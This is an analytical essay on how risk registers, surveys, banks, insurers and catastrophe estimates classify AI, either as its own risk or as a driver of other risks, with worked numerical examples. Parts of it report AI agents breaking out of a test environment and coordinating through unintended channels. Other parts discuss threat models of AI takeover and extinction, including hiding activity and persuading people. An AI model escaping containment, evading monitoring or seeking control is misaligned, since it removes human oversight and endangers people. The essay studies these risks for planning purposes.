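Arguably, planners often don't need to know the cause. The guide explains that Britain prepares for consequences that many risks share, "regardless of their cause". A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker using AI cut the power. This is a good argument for a final-channel rule in emergency planning, but a weaker one for prevention, because measures against storm damage, such as stronger power lines, don't stop hackers.

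### Where Britain put AI

Britain divided its risks into two lists. *Acute* risks are events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, and they go in the National Risk Register. *Chronic* risks are long-term problems such as climate change. The government took these out of the register in 2023, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, responded that officials now needed to promptly assess chronic risks, including extreme ones, looking 15 to 25 years ahead.

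The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which followed in July 2025, lists AI as one of 26 risks, in the same group as cyber security threats and the dominance of large technology companies. It explains that chronic risks "cause their own harms" but can also make acute risks more likely and more serious. Its entry for AI includes harms from the use of AI itself, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and a diagram connecting AI to other risks on the two lists, including cyberattack, fraud, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack.

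Some of the connections form chains. The diagram for technology companies shows that their dominance gives them more money to develop AI, which concentrates the risks from AI. The diagram for AI shows that it can increase the scale of fraud. An analyst who attributed fraud losses to both the companies and AI would face the same problem as the health researchers who had to separate obesity from high blood pressure. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* avoids this problem by not estimating how much one risk adds to another. It also doesn't score the risks, on the grounds that the usual scoring of likelihood and impact is less effective for long-lasting risks that affect whole systems.

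The arrangement resembles the Global Burden of Disease study's separate tables of causes and risk factors. But that study estimates how many deaths each risk factor accounts for, while the British documents do not show whether AI adds more to the risk of cyberattack or of fraud.

Fraud is itself a chronic risk on the British list. The 1,000 frauds in the invented country cost 100 million in total, but a register of acute risks would not include them either, with or without AI, because none would call for an emergency response.

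### The 2026 register

The register's 2026 edition, published on 14 July, has 95 entries, including eight that are variations on another entry. Seven are new.

- A cyberattack on data infrastructure, such as a large data centre
- Disruption to data infrastructure from other causes
- A cyberattack on water infrastructure
- Digital resilience failure, a mass outage like the one in July 2024 that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike
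- Interference in the democratic process
- Accidental damage to the national gas transmission network
- Serious disruption to the criminal justice system

The guide describes the last item as criminal justice disruption, while the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) mentions a cyberattack on police systems. These are probably two descriptions of the same entry. The BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from an institute for business continuity managers, gives 89 risks for the 2025 edition. The government removed one, the loss of Russian gas supplies, so adding seven brings the total to 95, or 96 if the two descriptions refer to separate entries.

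AI is not one of the seven, but the Cabinet Office linked the new cyber entries to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. The guide also requires risk owners to provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks such as AI worsen the acute risks they own. It gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate and make possible for less skilled attackers. AI is therefore a driver throughout the register, but its effect is included in the scores of other risks and not shown separately.

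The scores are too coarse to show much of that effect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the cyberattack on data infrastructure has a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths. If AI raised the chance of such an attack from 6 to 24 percent, it would account for three quarters of the risk, but the score would stay at 4. A much smaller rise, from 4 to 6 percent, would move the score from 3 to 4. A reader comparing two editions could easily misjudge where AI had made the most difference.

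### When the AI is the event

A risk register can treat AI as a driver only if it has an entry for the risk that AI contributes to. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control may cause a cyberattack, but it could also do something that no existing entry describes.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) made no commitment. He pointed to the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's separate AI risk register, one that includes loss of control. He gave no scenario, likelihood or impact for it. The new entries in July did not include loss of control.

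Such an event has since become easier to describe. In September, the minister for AI told Parliament about several incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's own AI Security Institute. In one, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended them to have. These incidents had a beginning and an end, which is how the guide defines an acute risk, so an official could now base a scenario on them.

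Narayan also gave a reason not to list AI separately. He said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If so, the incidents were failures of cyber security and may belong under a cyber entry. But ordinary cyber scenarios start with an attacker who wants to do damage, and here the operators had set their agents a task and the agents chose the method. A plan that begins by identifying the attacker would therefore be of little help.

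The government is funding both approaches. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes. One, on AI biosecurity, addresses AI as a driver of an established risk. The other, to build the capability to respond to incidents with AI agents, addresses AI as a source of emergencies in its own right.

Moving AI to a different list would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. A minister can use a likelihood score of 4 to compare one risk with others, but the score doesn't establish whether to accept that risk.

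### RAND's row for AI

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, lists AI separately as one of six threats. The other five are asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The United States Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study after Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk in 2022.

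The first consequence listed in AI's row is that it "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so three of the other five rows are partly about AI too. The row also lists harms that AI could cause more directly, such as destabilising governments and economies or taking power away from humans. A chart of the evidence behind each risk has separate entries for AI's effects on existing risks and for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a highly capable system whose goals conflict with ours.

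Willis and colleagues treated synthetic biology differently from AI, including it in the row for pandemics. Synthetic biology is also an enabling technology, which could help somebody design a more dangerous virus, but it is easier to place because most of its catastrophic scenarios end in an epidemic. AI's scenarios belong in several rows, so putting AI in any one row would have misplaced the scenarios that belong in the others.

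Likelihood estimates also differ between the rows. The estimate for supervolcanoes is one supereruption in roughly 15,000 years, while published estimates for nuclear war in this century run from negligible to above 80 percent. AI has no numerical estimate, and its likelihood is "deeply uncertain", partly because of how the row is defined. To estimate how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, an analyst needs the risk without AI, which is already disputed, and the factor by which AI multiplies it. A later RAND study on AI and human extinction started from the scenarios instead of the rows.

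The study also compares what governments could do about each threat. It suggests response and recovery measures for nuclear war (stockpiles of food and medicine) and pandemics (faster development of treatments). It marks this category "not applicable" for AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

That seems too pessimistic for the harms that AI amplifies. If somebody uses AI to design a virus and releases it, doctors will need the treatments listed under pandemics, which will be just as useful if nobody is sure how the virus came to exist. "Not applicable" is more defensible for the direct harms, since nobody could write a useful recovery plan for a loss of human control without knowing what had been lost. But it now looks dated for smaller direct harms. Britain is building a response capability for AI agents, and the agents' owners had to find out what the agents had done,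 stop them and tell the organisations affected.

A report can list AI under its own heading even if its analysts don't consider AI a separate danger. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, places AI next to quantum computing under "technological challenges". Cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction are in another chapter, on "threat vectors". The first chapter covers new technologies and the second covers the means that enemies might use, so the same AI-assisted attack could reasonably appear in both.

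### AI's rank in a survey

The choice of entries on a ranked list affects which risk comes first. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts, who assessed risks for 2026, the next two years and the next ten. Geoeconomic confrontation, such as trade wars and sanctions, ranked first for both 2026 and the next two years.

The survey has separate entries for "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", misinformation and disinformation, and cyber insecurity. For the next two years, experts ranked AI 30th of 33 risks, misinformation second and cyber insecurity sixth. For the next ten years, they ranked AI fifth, misinformation fourth and cyber insecurity eighth.

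AI's 30th place could mean that experts expected it to do harm mainly through other entries, so the rank doesn't show that they expected AI to do little damage by 2028. AI makes it easier to produce fake videos and write malicious software, and an expert who worries about these things can rate misinformation and cyber insecurity highly. The same expert may then rate the AI entry only on the harms that remain, such as job losses, unfair decisions and rogue systems.

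A simpler explanation is that the experts thought AI would become dangerous only later. The rankings fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require asking the experts how severe misinformation would be if AI did not improve further.

The effect of separate entries depends on how the question is asked. For the two- and ten-year lists, respondents rate the severity of every risk, so a high rating for misinformation does not lower the rating for AI. For 2026, they choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents were worried mainly about what people would do with AI that year. If eight of them chose misinformation, seven chose cyber insecurity and five chose AI, the AI entry would get 5 percent instead of 20.

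Merging misinformation into AI would also cause problems. Governments and trolls spread plenty of false stories without AI, and a combined entry would attribute all of them to AI, as an involvement rule would. The United Nations also surveyed about 1,300 people for its Global Risk Report, and found that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, had risen sharply. Its list has 28 risks and the Forum's has 33, so ranks on the two lists would not be comparable even if the people surveyed had identical opinions.

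### Banks, climate change and AI

Bank supervisors had to make the same choice about climate change a few years ago. Banks sort possible losses into types. *Credit risk* is the risk that borrowers won't repay, *market risk* is the risk that investments fall in value, and *operational risk* covers losses from failed systems, mistakes and crime. Climate change can cause all three kinds of loss. A flood that destroys a house may leave the owner unable to repay the mortgage, and a new carbon tax may bankrupt a coal company that has borrowed from the bank.

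The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, concluded in *Climate-related risk drivers and their transmission channels* (2021) that banks could capture climate-related losses within existing risk types. It treated climate change as a driver and credit risk as one of the channels.

Banks must hold capital against their risks. If climate change were its own type of risk, a bank might have to hold capital for a mortgage on a flooded house twice, under credit risk and under climate risk. Treating climate change as a driver of credit risk avoids this double counting, but someone still has to adjust the credit risk estimate to include it.

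In November 2020, the European Central Bank (ECB) told the banks it supervises that it expected them to treat climate change as a driver of existing risks, but many did not account for it. When the ECB tested 104 banks in 2022, around 60 percent had no framework for climate stress tests, and only about 20 percent considered climate risk when granting loans. A driver without its own entry in a risk register may have nobody responsible for it, and the people responsible for credit risk had models based on decades in which climate change mattered less.

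Financial supervisors have so far tended to treat AI as a driver of other risks. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, describes how AI could worsen existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as reliance on a few technology suppliers, traders who all react alike, and exposure to cyberattacks.

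A bank that records its operational losses under the Basel Committee's seven standard headings can classify most AI losses without adding a heading. If it refunds a customer who was deceived by a cloned voice, the refund is a loss from external fraud. If an AI supplier's systems go down, the loss comes under business disruption and system failures. If a lending model discriminates against some customers, the resulting loss comes under "clients, products and business practices".

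Many banks also have a *model risk* category for losses from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. A faulty AI lending model fits this description, but the fraudster's voice cloner does not, because the bank never relied on its output and may not know that it exists. If a bank made its model risk team responsible for "AI risk", the team would therefore cover only the AI that the bank itself uses.

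The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess how much risk each one poses. The inventory would list AI separately without treating it as a type of loss, but it has the same limit, because it would not include AI used by criminals. Banks could cover both their own AI and criminals' AI by keeping the existing headings and adding a field for AI's role, like the contributing causes on a death certificate. The climate tests suggest that someone would have to be responsible for filling it in.

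### How insurers found silent cyber

A driver of other risks that is not listed anywhere can still lead to large insurance claims. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and disabled their computers. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that were not written as cyber insurance but covered all risks of physical loss or damage except those specifically excluded.

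The insurers refused to pay because Western governments had blamed the Russian military for the malware, and the policies excluded hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, finding that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company that had nothing to do with a war. The parties settled in January 2024.

The industry calls this *silent cyber*, meaning cyber losses under policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude them. The insurer has taken on a risk without charging for it or knowing its size. One piece of malware can also damage thousands of insured companies on the same day, whereas fires mostly happen one at a time.

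In 2017 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, said it expected them to identify and manage silent cyber. Two years later Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The rule took effect for property damage policies in January 2020 and for other kinds of insurance in stages through July 2021.

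Lloyd's required insurers to choose whether to cover or exclude cyber losses. The new policy wordings then had to define these losses, and the definitions include rules for what counts. A marine clause from 2003, still widely used at the time, excluded losses from a computer used "as a means for inflicting harm". This exclusion applied to hacking but not to ordinary software faults. A standard property clause from 2019, known as LMA 5400, excludes losses from both, but restores cover for a fire that results directly from a malfunction. The insurer therefore pays if a software error overheats a factory's furnace and starts a fire, but not if a hacker does the same.

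### Policies that exclude AI

Most business policies also did not mention AI until recently. Since 2025, some American insurers have begun to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, prepared several optional exclusions for general liability insurance that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower one applies only to personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

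The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It applies to claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. It specifically includes a policyholder's failure to detect content that others made with AI, so a company whose accountant obeyed a cloned voice might not be covered even if it had never used AI itself. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its own for the time being.

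In these clauses, the phrase "arising out of" determines what counts, and American courts do not all read it the same way. The Supreme Court of Texas held in *Utica National Insurance v. American Indemnity* (2004) that the phrase requires but-for causation, though the cause need not be direct. In *Acceptance Insurance v. Syufy Enterprises* (1999), a California appeals court required only "a minimal causal connection or incidental relationship". A contractor's employee had hurt himself on a roof hatch on his way to work on the roof. The court found that the building owner's liability arose out of the contractor's work, even though the contractor had done nothing to the hatch.

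Under the California reading, a fraud could arise out of AI if the criminal had used a chatbot to correct the spelling of an email. That is close to an involvement rule. But the California case was about who was covered, and courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. An insurer that wanted to exclude such a fraud would be wise to say so in the policy.

Other phrases are stricter. In *Burlington Insurance v. NYC Transit Authority* (2017), a contractor's digging machine touched a live cable that the transit authority had failed to identify, and the explosion led to a worker's injury. The policy covered liability "caused, in whole or in part" by the contractor. The machine was a but-for cause of the injury, but New York's highest court held that these words require a *proximate* cause, one close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility to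 it. The contractor had done nothing wrong, so the policy did not apply. The court added that "arising out of" would have been broader. Under the stricter phrase, an AI tool that a criminal used as intended might not count as the cause of a fraud.

British judges have gone beyond the but-for test in another way. Many businesses were insured against income lost to a nearby outbreak of disease, and claimed when the government closed them during the Covid-19 pandemic. Insurers argued that the national lockdown would have happened without the local cases. In *FCA v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that every Covid-19 case in the country was an equal cause of the lockdown, although no single one had made a difference. Whether similar reasoning would apply to AI depends on the wording of the policy, but the ruling shows that a court can treat something as a cause of harm even if the same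 harm would have happened without it.

Suppose the banks in the invented country refund every victim, and one insurer covers the refunds under a policy that excludes losses arising out of anyone's use of AI. The banks' own detection systems screened all the payments.

| How a court reads the exclusion | Loss excluded, in millions | Loss the insurer pays, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does not mention AI | 0 | 100 |
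| Only money that would not have been lost without the fraudsters' AI | 9 | 91 |
| Every fraud in which the fraudster used AI | 30 | 70 |
| Every fraud with any connection to AI, including the banks' screening | 100 | 0 |

A court would probably reject the last reading, because it would leave the banks with no insurance just because they used a system that reduced their losses. A dispute over the difference between 9 and 30 million is more realistic. To win it, the banks would have to show what the fraudsters would have done without AI, even though the banks may not know who the fraudsters were.

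The gap would remain even if the banks also bought insurance that covers AI explicitly, such as the policy the start-up Armilla began selling in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's. That policy pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected, but the fraudsters' voice cloners worked as their makers intended. The banks' detection systems stopped 100 of 1,100 attempted frauds, or about 9 percent, so if the supplier had promised 8 percent, they performed well enough too. On the third reading, the banks' other policy would exclude the 30 million lost to fraudsters with AI because the loss is too closely connected to AI, and Armilla's would not pay because no AI tool had fallen short.

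## AI as a risk or a risk factor in estimates of global catastrophe

People who estimate the chance of a global catastrophe have almost no past cases to draw on, whereas insurers can check a policy's wording against past claims. Catastrophe estimates therefore depend even more on what counts as an AI disaster. Estimators usually start with a list of dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They can add AI to the list, treat it as something that makes the other dangers worse, or do both.

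Many estimates of global catastrophe use terms from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. An *existential risk* threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny from which the survivors could never recover. For Ord, a *risk factor* is anything that makes such a catastrophe more likely. The main example is war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war, but governments that are fighting each other stop cooperating and build more dangerous weapons.

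### Ord's formula

To measure a risk factor, Ord compares the probability of an existential catastrophe (X) at the factor's present level with the probability at its minimum level:

contribution = Pr(X | present level) − Pr(X | minimum level)

This measure is excess harm expressed as a probability. It puts risk factors on the same scale as named risks, because we can also ask how far the total risk would fall if a named risk, such as asteroids, were no longer a danger.

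In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord guessed that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of the total risk over the next century. He puts the total at 1 in 6, so great-power war contributes about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He puts nuclear war, as a named risk, at 1 in 1,000, based on a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. By these guesses, eliminating great-power war would reduce the total about 17 times as much as eliminating nuclear war.

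A risk factor can add substantially to total risk if it affects the largest individual risks. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so a factor that raised that risk by a tenth would add about 0.3 percentage points to the total. He estimates the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million, so a factor that made it ten times as large would add less than 0.001 percentage points.

Contributions from different factors overlap, so we cannot add them up, just as we cannot add attributable fractions. If rivalry between great powers leads a company to rush out an unsafe AI system that causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe counts in full towards both the rivalry and the AI. Ord told 80,000 Hours that after one factor is eliminated, eliminating a second won't reduce the risk by that factor's full estimated contribution.

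Ord also called the idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost anything people already value, such as better education, affects existential risk somehow, so they could relabel their existing work as reducing that risk and neglect the specific dangers. AI will soon affect most human activities, so it too will affect existential risk somehow, and we learn little from calling it a risk factor without an estimate of how much it contributes.

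That estimate again depends on the baseline. The minimum for great-power war is no war, but for AI it could be a world without AI or one in which AI stays as capable as it is now. The "present level" is also complicated, because Ord's estimates assume that people will respond to the growing dangers. The estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that people would carry on as before.

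### What "unaligned AI" covers

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at 1 in 10 over the next century, the highest estimate for any single risk in the book. Ord doesn't define exactly which disasters this covers, but mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control of the future. Ord also mentions people gradually handing over more power to AI, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, but introduces both as "other threats", so it is unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes them. It is equally unclear whether the estimate includes an AI that tries to follow its instructions but makes a catastrophic mistake, or one that never acts on its own but makes nuclear deterrence less stable.

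Ord's table of estimates has only one entry for AI, at 1 in 10. If that entry covers only AI systems that seize control, other AI disasters must be under different headings or missing from the table. A gradual disaster might belong with "other" human-made risks, which include dystopias and which Ord puts at 1 in 50. If Ord left out the rest, it probably wasn't because they were too unlikely, since the table includes stellar explosions at 1 in a billion.

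A pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus could go in either of two rows of the table. In the interview, Ord attributed most of the risk from engineered pandemics to small groups that want to kill everyone, because new technology lets far more people make such a weapon. If AI is part of that technology, the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics already includes its effect. But if an AI system released the same virus to take control, the deaths would presumably count under unaligned AI. Readers therefore can't use the table to work out the total risk that depends on AI, even if they accept every number in it.

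### The same risk in two lists

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 9 percent, and that it can happen in three mutually exclusive ways. We use an invented example so that we know how much of each risk requires AI.

| Catastrophe | Probability, in percent | Part that would not happen without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 5 | 5 |
| Pandemic | 3 | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 1 | 0.2 |
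| Total | 9 | 6.2 |

Of a total risk of 9 percent, a final-channel rule attributes 5 percentage points to AI, for the takeover alone. As a risk factor, AI contributes 6.2 points, because the risk without it would be 2.8 percent. Both figures are correct and consistent with the total.

An analyst who mixes the two lists might add the 6.2 points for AI from a study of risk factors to the 3 points for pandemics and 1 point for nuclear war from a list of risks. The total, 10.2 percent, is 1.2 points too high because the pandemics and nuclear wars that need AI are counted twice. This error is easy to avoid, though it is small compared with the uncertainty in real estimates, which Ord thinks could easily be three times too high or too low.

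The figure of 2.8 percent assumes that if AI had not taken over, nothing else would have gone wrong in those futures. But people who escaped an AI takeover would still face the other dangers. If 3 percent of those futures ended in a different catastrophe, removing AI would leave a risk of 2.95 percent. This correction is small, but it would be larger if the other dangers were greater.

AI may also lower some risks, for instance by helping scientists develop vaccines faster. Suppose the 3 percent for pandemics already includes such benefits, and that losing them would add 1.5 points. The total risk without AI would then be 4.3 percent, and AI's contribution by Ord's formula would be 4.7 points. That is less than the 5 points under the final-channel rule, even though AI makes two other risks worse, because the formula subtracts the risk AI prevents from the risk it adds.

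### Existing AI and slow collapse

Many writers on existential risk have focused on AI that is at least as generally capable as people. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose that weaker systems matter too. They hypothesize that some already documented effects of AI can make known existential risks more likely. They focus on how AI affects information and the balance of power between states, companies and citizens.

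Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the rivalry between the United States and China as an example of AI acting as a risk factor. If each government believes it is in a race for AI, both may cooperate less, cut corners on safety and invest in autonomous weapons. That could make war more likely and divert money and attention from other dangers. They point out that believing in a race could do this damage even if China's rise were not itself a danger.

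Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a good case that such causal pathways exist, but they don't estimate how much risk the pathways add. A pathway that requires several unlikely steps may add almost nothing. As Ord points out in discussing double catastrophes, if two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. AI's effect on international relations is a stronger candidate for adding substantial risk because, like great-power war, it could affect several large risks at once. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recognise that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, but they deliberately say little about this, so they describe gross harm without subtracting the benefits. The "current" AI they wrote about predates ChatGPT.

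Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

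Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot restore order because nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

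An analyst using a final-channel rule would probably classify this as a war or an economic collapse. If a solar storm had cut the power instead, the same weakened society might collapse in the same way, and the analyst would classify it as a natural disaster. With Ord's formula, the analyst would still attribute the collapse to AI, provided they treated all AI as one factor. If they measured each AI system separately, they might find that each contributed almost nothing, as with the five interchangeable voice cloners.

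Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Covid-19 reached almost every country, and their economies recovered. Ord finds it hard to see why even a nuclear war would have to end industrial society in a place like New Zealand. The accumulative hypothesis needs a reason why no such place would recover, and the scenario doesn't provide one.

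Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with warning signs and critical thresholds, and to test the hypothesis in simulations. Until researchers define those thresholds, it will be hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one that merely has many problems. In Kasirzadeh's view, decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, while accumulative risks call for a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings.

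### An AI that chooses its channel

Some researchers consider AI a separate risk because an AI that pursues its own ends could choose which other risks to act through. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, summarise the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that control over resources and decisions is useful for many goals, so a highly capable system might seek it even if it had no wish to harm anyone. The Federation of American Scientists also considers AI itself as a "threat actor", alongside the people who might misuse it.

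On this view, dividing the risk from such a system among pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear war is a mistake. Suppose the system would use a virus in 2 of the 5 points of risk assigned to AI takeover. Perfect protection against viruses would lower the risk by 2 points if the system had no alternative, but by only 1 if it found another way to take over in half of those cases. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking one route reduces the risk from that route, but that we can conclude little about the overall risk until someone has examined the alternatives.

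People can change their methods too. A terrorist group that fails to make a virus may build a bomb, yet Ord's table has a row for engineered pandemics and none for terrorists. Defenders of a separate entry for AI can answer that a very capable system would have more options than any terrorist group and would be better at finding them. This is a difference of degree, but it could be very large, depending on how many of the channels could produce the catastrophe.

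### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2024 assessment of global threats gave AI its own row. In 2025, RAND published a study of how AI might kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined how AI could cause extinction by exploiting nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but did not assess whether it would try.

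They concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and widely spread. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the radiation could not ruin all the usable farmland.

The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A single pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, and AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which AI would have to infect or kill by other means.

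Faster global warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because some people could move towards the poles. Certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause extinction this way, AI would have to arrange the production of the gases without international monitors stopping it.

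Vermeer's team thought that AI could not cause any of these extinctions by accident. To succeed, it would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

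The findings about nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide are useful because they don't depend on how intelligent the AI is. If launching every warhead would leave survivors, that is true whether people or an AI launch them. AI could still make nuclear war more likely, but nuclear weapons alone would not cause extinction. The finding about industrial gases supports treating AI as a separate risk. Few people would want to make the planet uninhabitable for themselves and everyone else, so this danger hardly appears on ordinary lists of risks. It becomes a serious concern only with an agent that wants people gone and can survive in a climate that would kill them.

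The Sociable reported the study as finding that AI is "currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own", but the study tested whether extinction was possible and did not estimate its probability.

The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory made two main criticisms in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. The first was that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The second was that an AI could take control long before it could kill everyone. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01 percent. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

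The criticism about control is persuasive, although the Dutch example makes taking control look too easy. The Dutch army had already been fighting for several days, and an occupying force was on Dutch soil. An AI would also need some way to enforce its control. But taking control requires different conditions from killing everyone, and the study examined only the conditions for killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes, each of which needs its own argument. The study provides strong evidence about extinction through three channels but very little about a future in which people survive and lose control.

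The criticism that RAND left out other methods is harder to judge. A commenter on the Observatory's article argued that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name one RAND had missed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds to this kind of demand by arguing that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined a virus as a weapon. Nuclear winter is a more recent example. Ord notes that scientists first proposed it in the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first atomic bombs.

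These examples justify leaving some probability for methods nobody has thought of, but they don't indicate how much. The same argument applies to any powerful new technology, though it is stronger for AI because an intelligent system, unlike a bomb, could look for new methods itself.

### Origin, spread and final blow

Much of the disagreement comes from giving a long chain of events a single name. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg instead divide an extinction risk into three stages: how it starts, how it spreads across the world, and how it kills the last people. Each stage has its own kind of defence. Prevention stops the disaster from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive.

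| Scenario | How it starts | How it spreads | What kills the last people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists design a virus with a chatbot | People with AI's help | Infection | Disease |
| An AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening | AI error | Retaliation between states | Famine |
| An AI releases a virus to get rid of humanity | The AI's decision | Infection | The AI hunts down isolated survivors |

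A final-channel rule uses only the last column, so it would attribute one of these extinctions to AI, while an involvement rule would attribute all three. Analysts who use the full scheme don't have to choose between these rules, because they can record AI's part at each stage. The scheme also helps to interpret RAND's result that the main obstacle for a pathogen was the last stage, where isolated communities survive. A chatbot that helps terrorists make a virus doesn't help overcome that obstacle, but an AI that keeps acting after the pandemic might.

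Recording the stages separately can also show that AI's combined effect is much larger than its effect at any one stage. Suppose that without AI, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody releases an engineered virus this century, a 20 percent chance that a released virus spreads worldwide, and a 1 percent chance that a worldwide outbreak kills everyone. Multiplying these gives an extinction risk of 0.02 percent. If AI doubles the chance at each stage, the risk becomes eight times as high, or 0.16 percent.

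AI then accounts for 87.5 percent of the risk. An analyst who looked only at the first stage would find that AI had doubled the risk, and would attribute 50 percent of the risk to AI. Three specialists who each studied a different stage would all report 50 percent, and their answers would add up to 150 percent.

The scheme works best for disasters that kill people. If people gradually give AI control over governments and companies until they can't take it back, there may be no starting event or final blow. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this path separately, as a transfer of authority followed by the loss of any realistic way to reverse it.

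### The wording of forecasting questions

People in the AI industry often summarise their fears as p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison is ambiguous, because a nuclear war started by an AI could count as both.

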